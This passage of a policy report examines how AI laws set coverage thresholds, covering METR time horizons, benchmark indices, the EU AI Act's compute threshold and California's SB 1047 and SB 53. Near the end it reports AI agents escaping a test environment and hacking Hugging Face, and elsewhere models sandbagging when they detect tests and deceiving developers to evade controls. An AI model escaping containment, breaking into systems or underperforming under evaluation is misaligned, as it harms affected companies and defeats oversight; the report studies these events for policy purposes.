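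For example, Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR considers it reasonable either to include or to exclude those tasks, but a law covering models with a horizon above eight hours would have covered Opus 4.6 only if they were included.

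METR also changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve dropped more steeply without the failures on easy tasks. If a law set a threshold for this estimate, a developer might therefore lower a model's score by improving its performance on short tasks.

The times humans take to complete the tasks are another source of error. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR could not get valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. They also find that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

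The tasks have also become too easy to measure the best models reliably. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

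Speed is less of an obstacle here than for laboratory trials. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, which a regulator could probably accept. But it doesn't have the capacity to test every model, and its May update had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### A single score for ability

Another approach is to combine many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They assume that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. The model's expected score is then

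score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. GPT-5's capability was 2.65 and GPT-4o's was 1.77. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula would predict scores of about 88% and 33%. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published index uses a scale that is easier to read, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

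An index like this lets a regulator compare models that never took the same test, and it is fairly reliable. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and it predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). *Messier* (2026) describes a scale that was built from a different set of benchmarks and ranked 74 models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

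The index is known to err because it uses one number to describe a model's ability. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The same could happen in biology, where a small model trained on virology papers might get a low overall score and still be the one a legislature should worry about.

The index is also too coarse to separate the leading models. Ho, Denain and colleagues found the top ten within about 0.2 units of one another, which is about four or five months of progress at the frontier's rate of about 0.55 units a year. A regulator could more safely use the index to exempt models far below the leaders, as long as it tested specialised models separately.

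### The quality of the benchmarks

All of these measures depend on good test questions. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

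Bean and colleagues give the example of questions taken from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on these questions doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. A biology test could mislead in the same way if its questions came from whichever papers were easiest to find.

Judging benchmarks is difficult. When pairs of reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Officials deciding whether a test was good enough for a law would probably disagree at least as often.

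Governments have created or assigned public bodies to improve measurement. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models and publishes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, which Zhang and colleagues used for part of their study. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance recommends that evaluations imitate the conditions in which people will use a model, as Gupta and colleagues note. The European Commission can draw on its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre.

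These bodies still have few agreed methods. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), citing the UK institute, reports that the evaluation of advanced AI has "virtually no established standards of best practice". Bommasani and colleagues also noted the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation when they advised California in 2025. Even "uplift" has no settled meaning. The research organisation RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute is concerned with how bad actors might use AI to cause harm.

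### What outsiders can check

A regulator can't rely on a score that only the developer has seen. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They want independent auditors to have secure access to confidential material, and propose four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible and the best current practice reaches only the lowest.

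Even an auditor with good access may be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That's a reasonable concern, but if Anthropic's model were exempt from a law, a rival that had to comply would have no way to contest the decision. A regulator with the legal power to see the evidence could solve part of this problem.

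Audit results also go out of date. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An exemption based on one test would need conditions, such as retesting after any major change.

### Why failing a test proves less than passing it

A model's test score is a lower bound on its ability, unless it had memorised the answers. The score reflects what the model did for one tester, with particular instructions and tools and a limited budget. If the model failed a dangerous task, a more skilled tester might still have got it to succeed.

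The biology studies show that novices can get much less out of a model than it is capable of. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, although the appearance of the cells mattered to their work. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then perform below their ability.

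Accurate measurement matters more for narrowing a law than for widening one. A regulator can justify adding a model to a law by pointing to something dangerous the model did, but exempting a model means relying on things it did not do, which is weaker evidence.

### What the errors cost

An imperfect test may still be good enough. Suppose a law covers 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous enough to warrant its duties. A test correctly flags 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 190. The regulator exempts every model that the test does not flag. On average, the results would be:

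| | Still covered | Exempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant the duty | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9.5 | 180.5 | 190 |
| Total | 18.5 | 181.5 | 200 |

Narrowing the law raises the share of covered models that warrant the duty from one in twenty to almost half. If the duty costs $2 million per model, exempting the harmless models saves 180.5 × $2 million, or $361 million. The developer of the missed model also saves $2 million, which barely changes the total. Narrowing is therefore worthwhile only if the duty would have averted less than about $361 million of expected harm from the missed model.

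Whether the duty is worth keeping for all 200 models depends mostly on how bad the worst case is. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the duty would have to cut its probability by more than 36 percentage points. Few reporting rules could do that, so the regulator should narrow the law. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a cut of 0.37 percentage points would be enough to keep the law broad.

The savings from narrowing also depend on the cost of the duty. If it were $50,000 per model instead of $2 million, narrowing would save only about $9 million, and a small reduction in risk would outweigh that. Testing all 200 models at $500,000 each would take $100 million off the savings in the original example.

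### Errors that tests share

A regulator could try to catch the missed model by adding a second test and exempting only the models that both tests clear. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, both will miss a dangerous model 1% of the time (10% × 10%). The expected number of missed models falls from 1 to 0.1. The number of harmless models still covered rises from 9.5 to about 18.5, so the savings drop by only $18 million, to $343 million.

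But tests often fail for the same reason. Suppose that half of each test's misses come from a shared cause, such as no tester knowing a technique that would draw out a model's ability. Each test still misses 10% of dangerous models, but both tests miss about 5.3% of them. The regulator should expect to miss about 0.53 models, roughly five times as many as simple multiplication gives.

Shared causes are easy to find. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from existing ones, so a flaw in one set of questions can spread to many tests. Every biology test done on a computer leaves out the physical skill needed in a laboratory. Such shared causes may explain why *Messier* can agree so closely with Epoch AI's index without showing that either measures danger.

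The errors can also affect many models at once. Suppose a test is given to ten dangerous models a year and misses one in ten on average. It might miss one every year, or it might catch all ten in most years and miss all ten when a new training method spreads through the industry. A regulator could therefore learn very little about the tenth year from nine years without a miss.

Nobody knows the real detection rate either. Measuring it would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous, and no such collection exists, which is partly why the 90% in the example is invented. If the true rate were 60%, the test would miss four dangerous models instead of one, but the savings from exempting harmless models would be the same.

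A second measure helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Training compute is a crude proxy for dangerous capabilities, but it stays the same however badly a model scores on a test. A regulator that exempted only models with both low test scores and low training compute would be less vulnerable to errors shared across tests, though it would keep more harmless models under the law.

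## How has the European Union used its power to move its threshold?

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the 10^25 FLOP threshold and requires it to do so when technology makes that necessary. The Commission hasn't changed it yet. The consolidated law on its *Article 51* page still had the original number after the EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026. But the Commission has narrowed a lower threshold through guidelines, and developers can ask it to exempt individual models.

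### How a model comes under the stricter rules

The Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Every developer of such a model has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of systemic-risk models also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

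A model belongs in the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The required level is therefore relative, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission expects it to change over time.

Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts, so they may have to notify the Commission before the model is trained.

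The developer can use the notification to rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it has to show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the guidelines, it can submit test results or forecasts of them, along with details such as the number of parameters. Safeguards such as refusing dangerous requests can't get a highly capable model out of the stricter tier, because the Commission regards them as part of what the tier requires. The stricter duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

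The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

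An efficient model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP might match the most advanced models and so meet the definition in Article 3(64). But under the guidelines, a developer currently has to notify the Commission only if its model reaches the compute threshold, or a related one for modified models. Unless the Commission finds the model and designates it, the stricter rules are unlikely to affect it.

### How a delegated act works

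Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts "when necessary" to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. A delegated act is a binding rule that changes non-essential parts of a law without new legislation. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the thresholds and to add benchmarks and other indicators.

Article 97 sets out the procedure. The Commission drafts the act, consults experts from the member states, and normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the act, the Commission sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the national governments. Either can block the act, but neither can amend it. Blocking it requires a majority of all members in the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act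 takes effect when the time runs out, or earlier if both confirm that they won't object. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

A new threshold would therefore take effect three to six months after the Commission adopted it, and drafting it would take time before that. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's central scenario, it roughly doubles in six months, so a threshold that was right when adopted could be half as high as it should be when it took effect. That error is small compared with the one that has built up since negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Three years of growth at the same rate multiply the largest run by almost 100, so the procedure can't explain much of the delay in moving the threshold.

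The lack of a deadline probably explains more. The Commission can choose when to adopt such measures if the law does not specify timing, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But EU courts do enforce firm deadlines. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013, as a regulation required. Anyone who brought a similar case about the AI threshold would first have to prove that a change had become necessary.

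### What the guidelines narrowed

The Commission can issue guidelines without asking the Parliament or the Council. These guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act refers to "significant generality" but gives no test for it. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The number comes from a passage in the Act about models with at least a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

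The test is only indicative. The law does not cover a model that only transcribes speech, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. It does cover a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP if that model can, exceptionally, do a wide range of tasks well.

The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in a consultation that ran from April 22 to May 22, 2025. It then noticed that its examples below 10^23 FLOP were research models from universities and non-profits, which it didn't think the Act should cover, and it published the higher threshold on July 18. It could narrow the scope within three months because the threshold was in its own draft guidelines and not in the Act.

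The guidelines also narrow the law for companies that modify someone else's model. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that many European businesses adapt existing models and shouldn't face the full duties for a small change. A company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the company's duties then cover only the modification. The original developer can't use this rule, because the guidelines treat everything it does after the main training run as work on the same model.

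A company that modified Llama 3.1, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, would cross this line at about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original had taken 10^27 FLOP, the company could use up to 3.3 × 10^26, or 33 times the systemic-risk threshold, before it counted as a provider. The rule makes sense for the small adaptations that the spokesperson described, but much less for a well-funded company that does large amounts of reinforcement learning on another company's model. The Commission can still assess such cases individually, since the one-third rule is also only indicative.

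### The record up to December 2026

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, described 10^25 as an initial threshold that the Commission might update. At that time, only a handful of companies made models above it.

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts. In one of them, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The studies do not represent the Commission's views.

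In February 2026 the regulatory news service MLex obtained an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year. LexisNexis' headline on the list includes a review of the compute threshold among them. But Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that the Commission had given lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so.

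The European Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026, so no panel could raise an alert during the first ten months in which the systemic-risk duties applied. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to November 23. Members had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models escaped containment, and were deciding what to work on first in areas such as evaluations, cyber risk and biological weapons. The account doesn't mention any advice on the threshold.

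As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any draft delegated act on the threshold, any designation, any decision on a rebuttal, or the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. It may have made decisions that outsiders can't see, because developers submit their notifications through a confidential system.

### Would 10^26 be a better number?

Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think 10^25 catches too many, including models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. But lowering it would bring in many old models, so they would lower it only as a last resort and use other powers to deal with efficient new ones. They also want the Commission to adjust the threshold using evidence from covered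 models, and to raise it if evaluations keep finding little risk in the models just above it.

A higher threshold also fits the Act's relative target. When negotiators agreed on the Act, the training compute of the largest known model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, was about five times the threshold. If Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP for today's leading models is right, a threshold set at the same ratio would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

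Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure makes raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP much less attractive. The Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP fit the description in Article 3(64), and the higher threshold would remove the presumption for any of them trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues argued that the threshold can be imperfect because the Commission can designate any models the threshold misses. This argument is convincing only if designation works, and so far the Commission has put off work on the criteria, the panel is new, and no designation is publicly known. Raising the threshold before building up designation would leave a gap for the kind of model that Anthropic described.

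The Commission could instead add a capability test to the compute threshold, as Article 51(3) allows. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another of the six studies, proposes one based on benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. It uses principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the few underlying dimensions that explain most of the differences between models' scores, and weights each benchmark accordingly. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reaches that of a chosen reference model. A model that does badly on individual benchmarks doesn't have to take the rest, which saves effort.

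This test could catch an efficient model that the compute threshold misses. It could also give the developer of a mediocre model that used a lot of compute a standard way to show that the model doesn't belong in the stricter tier. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, but use GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as an example. If the Commission wrote GPT-4o into law and never updated it, the test would catch more and more models as the frontier advanced, just as the 10^25 threshold has. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the whole test every six months. Like Epoch AI's index, the test could still miss specialised abilities, such as those in biology.

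### Reasons for waiting

One reason to wait is legal certainty. A large training run takes two to six months and companies plan it well in advance, so a sudden change could impose duties on a model that its developer had expected to be exempt. This is a good argument against lowering the threshold without notice, but a weak one against raising it, since that only removes duties. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator could publish a non-binding projected range for future thresholds to help companies plan.

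The Commission is also short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Drafting a delegated act would take some of these people away from investigating serious incidents. But a low threshold creates work too, because each additional model brings notifications and reports that staff have to read. Erben and colleagues treat limited capacity as a reason to raise the threshold.

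The lack of an agreed replacement is a better reason for keeping the current threshold. Capability tests are still unreliable, as the uplift studies and time horizons showed, and the Anthropic disclosure suggests that raising the compute threshold alone could exempt some models that should be covered. If the Commission had followed the advice to raise it to 10^26 in 2025, it might now be under pressure to lower it again.

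Waiting to change the threshold also had fairly minor consequences until recently. Developers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and access to models, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A developer whose model was trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP and is far behind the leaders now has much more reason to spend money on compliance. The case for keeping the threshold where it is has therefore weakened over the past year, though so has the case for simply multiplying it by ten.

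### Does rebuttal already do the narrowing?

In principle, rebuttals could exempt many of the models that a higher threshold would exclude. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and it scores far below the leading models on every major test. The model is above the threshold, but it doesn't match the most advanced models, so it doesn't meet the definition in Article 3(64). The company can present its test results, and the Commission can exempt the model without changing the rule for other models. Since the Commission examines each model's capabilities, it is less likely to exempt a dangerous one than if it raised the threshold.

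The Commission can also easily reverse such an exemption. The guidelines require the developer to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then withdraw its acceptance. It can also designate the model later.

The Act treats rebuttal as an exception, which was reasonable when nearly every model above the 10^25 threshold was among the leaders. But forecasters expected about 77 models to be above it by the end of 2026, and most of them can't be among the 10 or 20 most advanced. If the Commission reads "exceptionally" strictly, the category will still include many models that don't fit its definition. If it reads the word generously, exemption will become the normal result, but each developer will have to go through a procedure to get it.

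The workload might be manageable. If each rebuttal took two officials one month, 30 rebuttals would take 60 person-months, or about a seventh of a 36-person unit's annual capacity. The cost to developers is harder to estimate. Small companies may find it cheaper to comply, or to keep a model out of Europe, than to argue that the presumption is manifestly wrong. Publishing the decisions would help, because companies could see which arguments had worked and outsiders could check whether the Commission had exempted a dangerous model.

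Rebuttal also does little for models that become outdated. A developer presents its arguments with the notification, and the guidelines call for comparing the model with the most advanced ones at that time. A developer whose model was among the leaders then has no grounds for rebuttal, even if dozens of other models overtake it within two years. Article 52 lets developers of designated models ask for reassessment, but not developers whose models were classified through the compute threshold. For an ageing model in the second group, the clearest way out of the stricter tier is a delegated act that raises the threshold.

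## What has the 10^26 line taught California and other American states?

American lawmakers took the 10^26 threshold from a federal order that used it as a placeholder. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies must report to the government and to keep that definition up to date. The threshold applied only until the Secretary issued a definition. California later put the number into a statute but gave no official the power to change it.

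### How a placeholder became law

The order was mainly about capability. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by how well the model could perform tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts design biological weapons. Training compute was the interim test for who had to report. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. This covered small specialised models, which a general threshold is likely to miss.

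The Department of Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, a little over ten months after the order, and kept the 10^26 threshold. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. So the placeholder was never replaced, and the states that copied it left out the instruction to update it. California's statute also has no lower threshold for biological models.

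### The two versions of SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, was the first serious attempt to put the 10^26 threshold into state law. Its May 2024 text also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. The final text dropped this performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

The performance test was meant to keep efficient models from falling outside the law. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. By 2029, five years after the bill, a developer could match a 2024 model of 10^26 operations with about 5.5 × 10^23. If 10^26 operations cost $31 million by then, as in the projection cited earlier, that training run would cost about $170,000. The May text would still have covered the model, which is right if models at that level are dangerous, but if they aren't,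 the law would have applied to many university laboratories unnecessarily.

Developers would also have struggled to apply the test. Nobody had released a model trained with 10^26 operations when the Senate voted, so there were no scores to compare a new model with.

The cost floor protected small developers, but the amount of computing it exempted would have grown as computing got cheaper. At the 2029 price, $100 million buys about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, and better methods would achieve more with each operation. On the same assumptions, the final text would not have covered a model trained in 2029 for just under $100 million, even though matching that model with 2024 methods would have taken almost 600 times the original threshold.

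From 2027, the final text would have let the state's Government Operations Agency reset the compute number by regulation. The regulations would have needed a board's approval to take effect, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. The agency could not have changed the $100 million floor. If costs fall steadily along the projected path, 10^26 operations cost about $81 million in 2026, so the floor is already stricter than the compute number. The agency could have exempted more models by raising the compute number substantially, but lowering it would not have covered any more models.

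The final text would therefore have excluded the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 operations, whatever the agency did. The May text would almost certainly have covered those that advanced the frontier.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his reasons was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold but much lighter duties.

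### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and sets two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must also publish a detailed framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

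The revenue test replaces SB 1047's cost floor as the protection for small companies. It weakens the law less, because a start-up above the compute threshold moves to the lighter tier instead of leaving the law altogether. But the test still measures sales, not danger, so a new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product would be in the lighter tier even if its model were the most capable in the world.

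A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General revise the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, but the final law leaves that power out. The Attorney General also enforces the law, and a prosecutor who decides whom a law covers has an obvious temptation to cover more people. That is a decent argument against giving the Attorney General this power, but it is a reason to give it to somebody else rather than to nobody. SB 53 built on a report to the governor by Bommasani and colleagues, who had wanted officials to be able to replace a metric that was no longer useful.

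California's initial decisions, including which companies to cover, may be hard to undo, and Ziosi and colleagues expect them to shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

### A yearly review without the power to act

SB 53 has an annual review instead of rulemaking. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature can ignore the advice. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its threshold itself but has no deadline for doing so.

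The State of California's register of agency reports has a page for this duty, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. As of August 7, 2026, the page showed no filing for the first review. It already lists deadlines up to 2039 and gives no end date.

According to the California Department of Technology, the law sets out what the department has to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
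- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them
- how simple the definition is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify who is covered

The last three items on the list all favour training compute over capability evaluations, and no item covers how well a definition tracks danger. A department that followed the list as written would have trouble recommending a capability test, even if it thought the test tracked danger much better than compute does.

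The department's instructions also suggest a relative target, since its recommendations on "frontier model" are meant to ensure that the term still applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the largest models now take about 10^27 operations, the obvious recommendation is to raise the threshold. That would exempt older and weaker models but put the efficient Claude models even further below the line. The law lets the department consider recent evidence and the scientific literature, so the department could recommend a second test for models that reach the frontier with less compute.

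The department accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, so commenters could not consider some relevant evidence that came later. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems that July, and Anthropic disclosed its compute figures in December. The department can still take both into account.

Even a good recommendation would take time to become law. If the department files one on January 1, 2027, and the legislature passes a bill that September, the new definition would apply from January 2028, because an ordinary California statute takes effect the January after it passes. Between the recommendation and that date, the largest training run would grow about 4.6-fold in Epoch AI's central scenario. The legislature can make a bill take effect immediately only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

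### Who has trained a modified model?

SB 53 addresses the main weakness of counting pretraining alone by also counting the compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is therefore over the 10^26 threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

The law is less clear when two companies share the work. Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and another spends 4 × 10^25 improving it. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used enough compute to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, neither company has, so neither owes the duties that a single company would owe for building the same model.

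The same wording protects small firms. A start-up that makes a minor change to a model as large as Grok-3 may end up with a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. SB 1047's final text set a lower threshold, covering anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to modify a model that was already covered. SB 1047 would have covered a company that used 4 × 10^25 operations to modify such a model, but SB 53 probably doesn't.

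Distillation is harder still, because SB 53's definition doesn't mention it. A developer might train a small model with 10^24 operations on the output of a much larger one. A regulator could count only those 10^24 operations, add the compute used to generate the output, which is usually modest, or add all the compute used to train the large model. Only the last method puts the small model over the threshold, and it might cover far too many models, because chatbot text is now all over the internet and most new models learn from some of it.

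New York's legislature tried to solve this with cost thresholds. The bill it passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and models distilled from them for more than $5 million. At the projected 2026 price, $5 million buys about 6 × 10^24 operations. The $5 million threshold would leave out hobbyists but could include a serious commercial effort. It would also miss a dangerous model that somebody distilled for $1 million.

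### One number in three states

New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, replacing its spending test with the $500 million revenue test. Illinois followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Shared definitions are convenient for developers, who only have to work out once whether they are covered. They also make the threshold harder to move, and a state acting alone can widen the category much more easily than it can narrow it. If California raised its number to 10^27 and the other two states did nothing, a developer with a model at 3 × 10^26 would be free of one set of duties but still have two very similar ones. The developer would gain little, and California would lose its direct source of information about the model. If California lowered its number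 instead, the change would affect developers at once, because they have to comply with the broadest law that applies to them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

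SB 53's threshold for a "critical safety incident" does not depend on compute. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody can easily fall outside both categories. The law can therefore cover the right company and still miss the event, and changing the 10^26 line would not have helped here.

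Wiener told Pho that Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law. The older bill, SB 1047, looks better on this point. It would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. The agents' behaviour seems to fit that description, although OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had increased.

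In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, Newsom ordered a review that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch", according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to make recommendations on at least four subjects. Those four, which do not include the compute threshold, are placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories, having outsiders verify the companies' safety documents, requiring a kill switch for frontier models, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control.

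Newsom released the agency's report on November 18. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) go well beyond disclosure. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and would need verified ways to shut their models down. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

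These proposals make it more important to cover the right companies. A company wrongly covered by SB 53 today mostly has to write reports. Under the new proposals, it would also have to pay for independent testing at every stage. If covering a harmless model costs ten times as much, coverage has to be ten times as likely to prevent a disaster to be justified.

The governor's office says "all AI companies must follow" the baseline standards. Read literally, that would remove the compute threshold for these duties, and a two-person company would have to meet them. The legislature could avoid this by applying basic standards widely and requiring the expensive testing only for the most capable models, but it would then need a good definition of those models.

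California's legislature may take this up soon. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers before then. The Department of Technology's first review is also due in January, so the legislature could consider new duties and a new definition together. It should do so, because a definition that is tolerable for a reporting law may be much too broad for one that requires testing.

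### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

California's law points towards a higher threshold, but Anthropic wants Congress to adopt a lower one. A bill the company drafted, which was circulating in Congress in October 2026, would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models.

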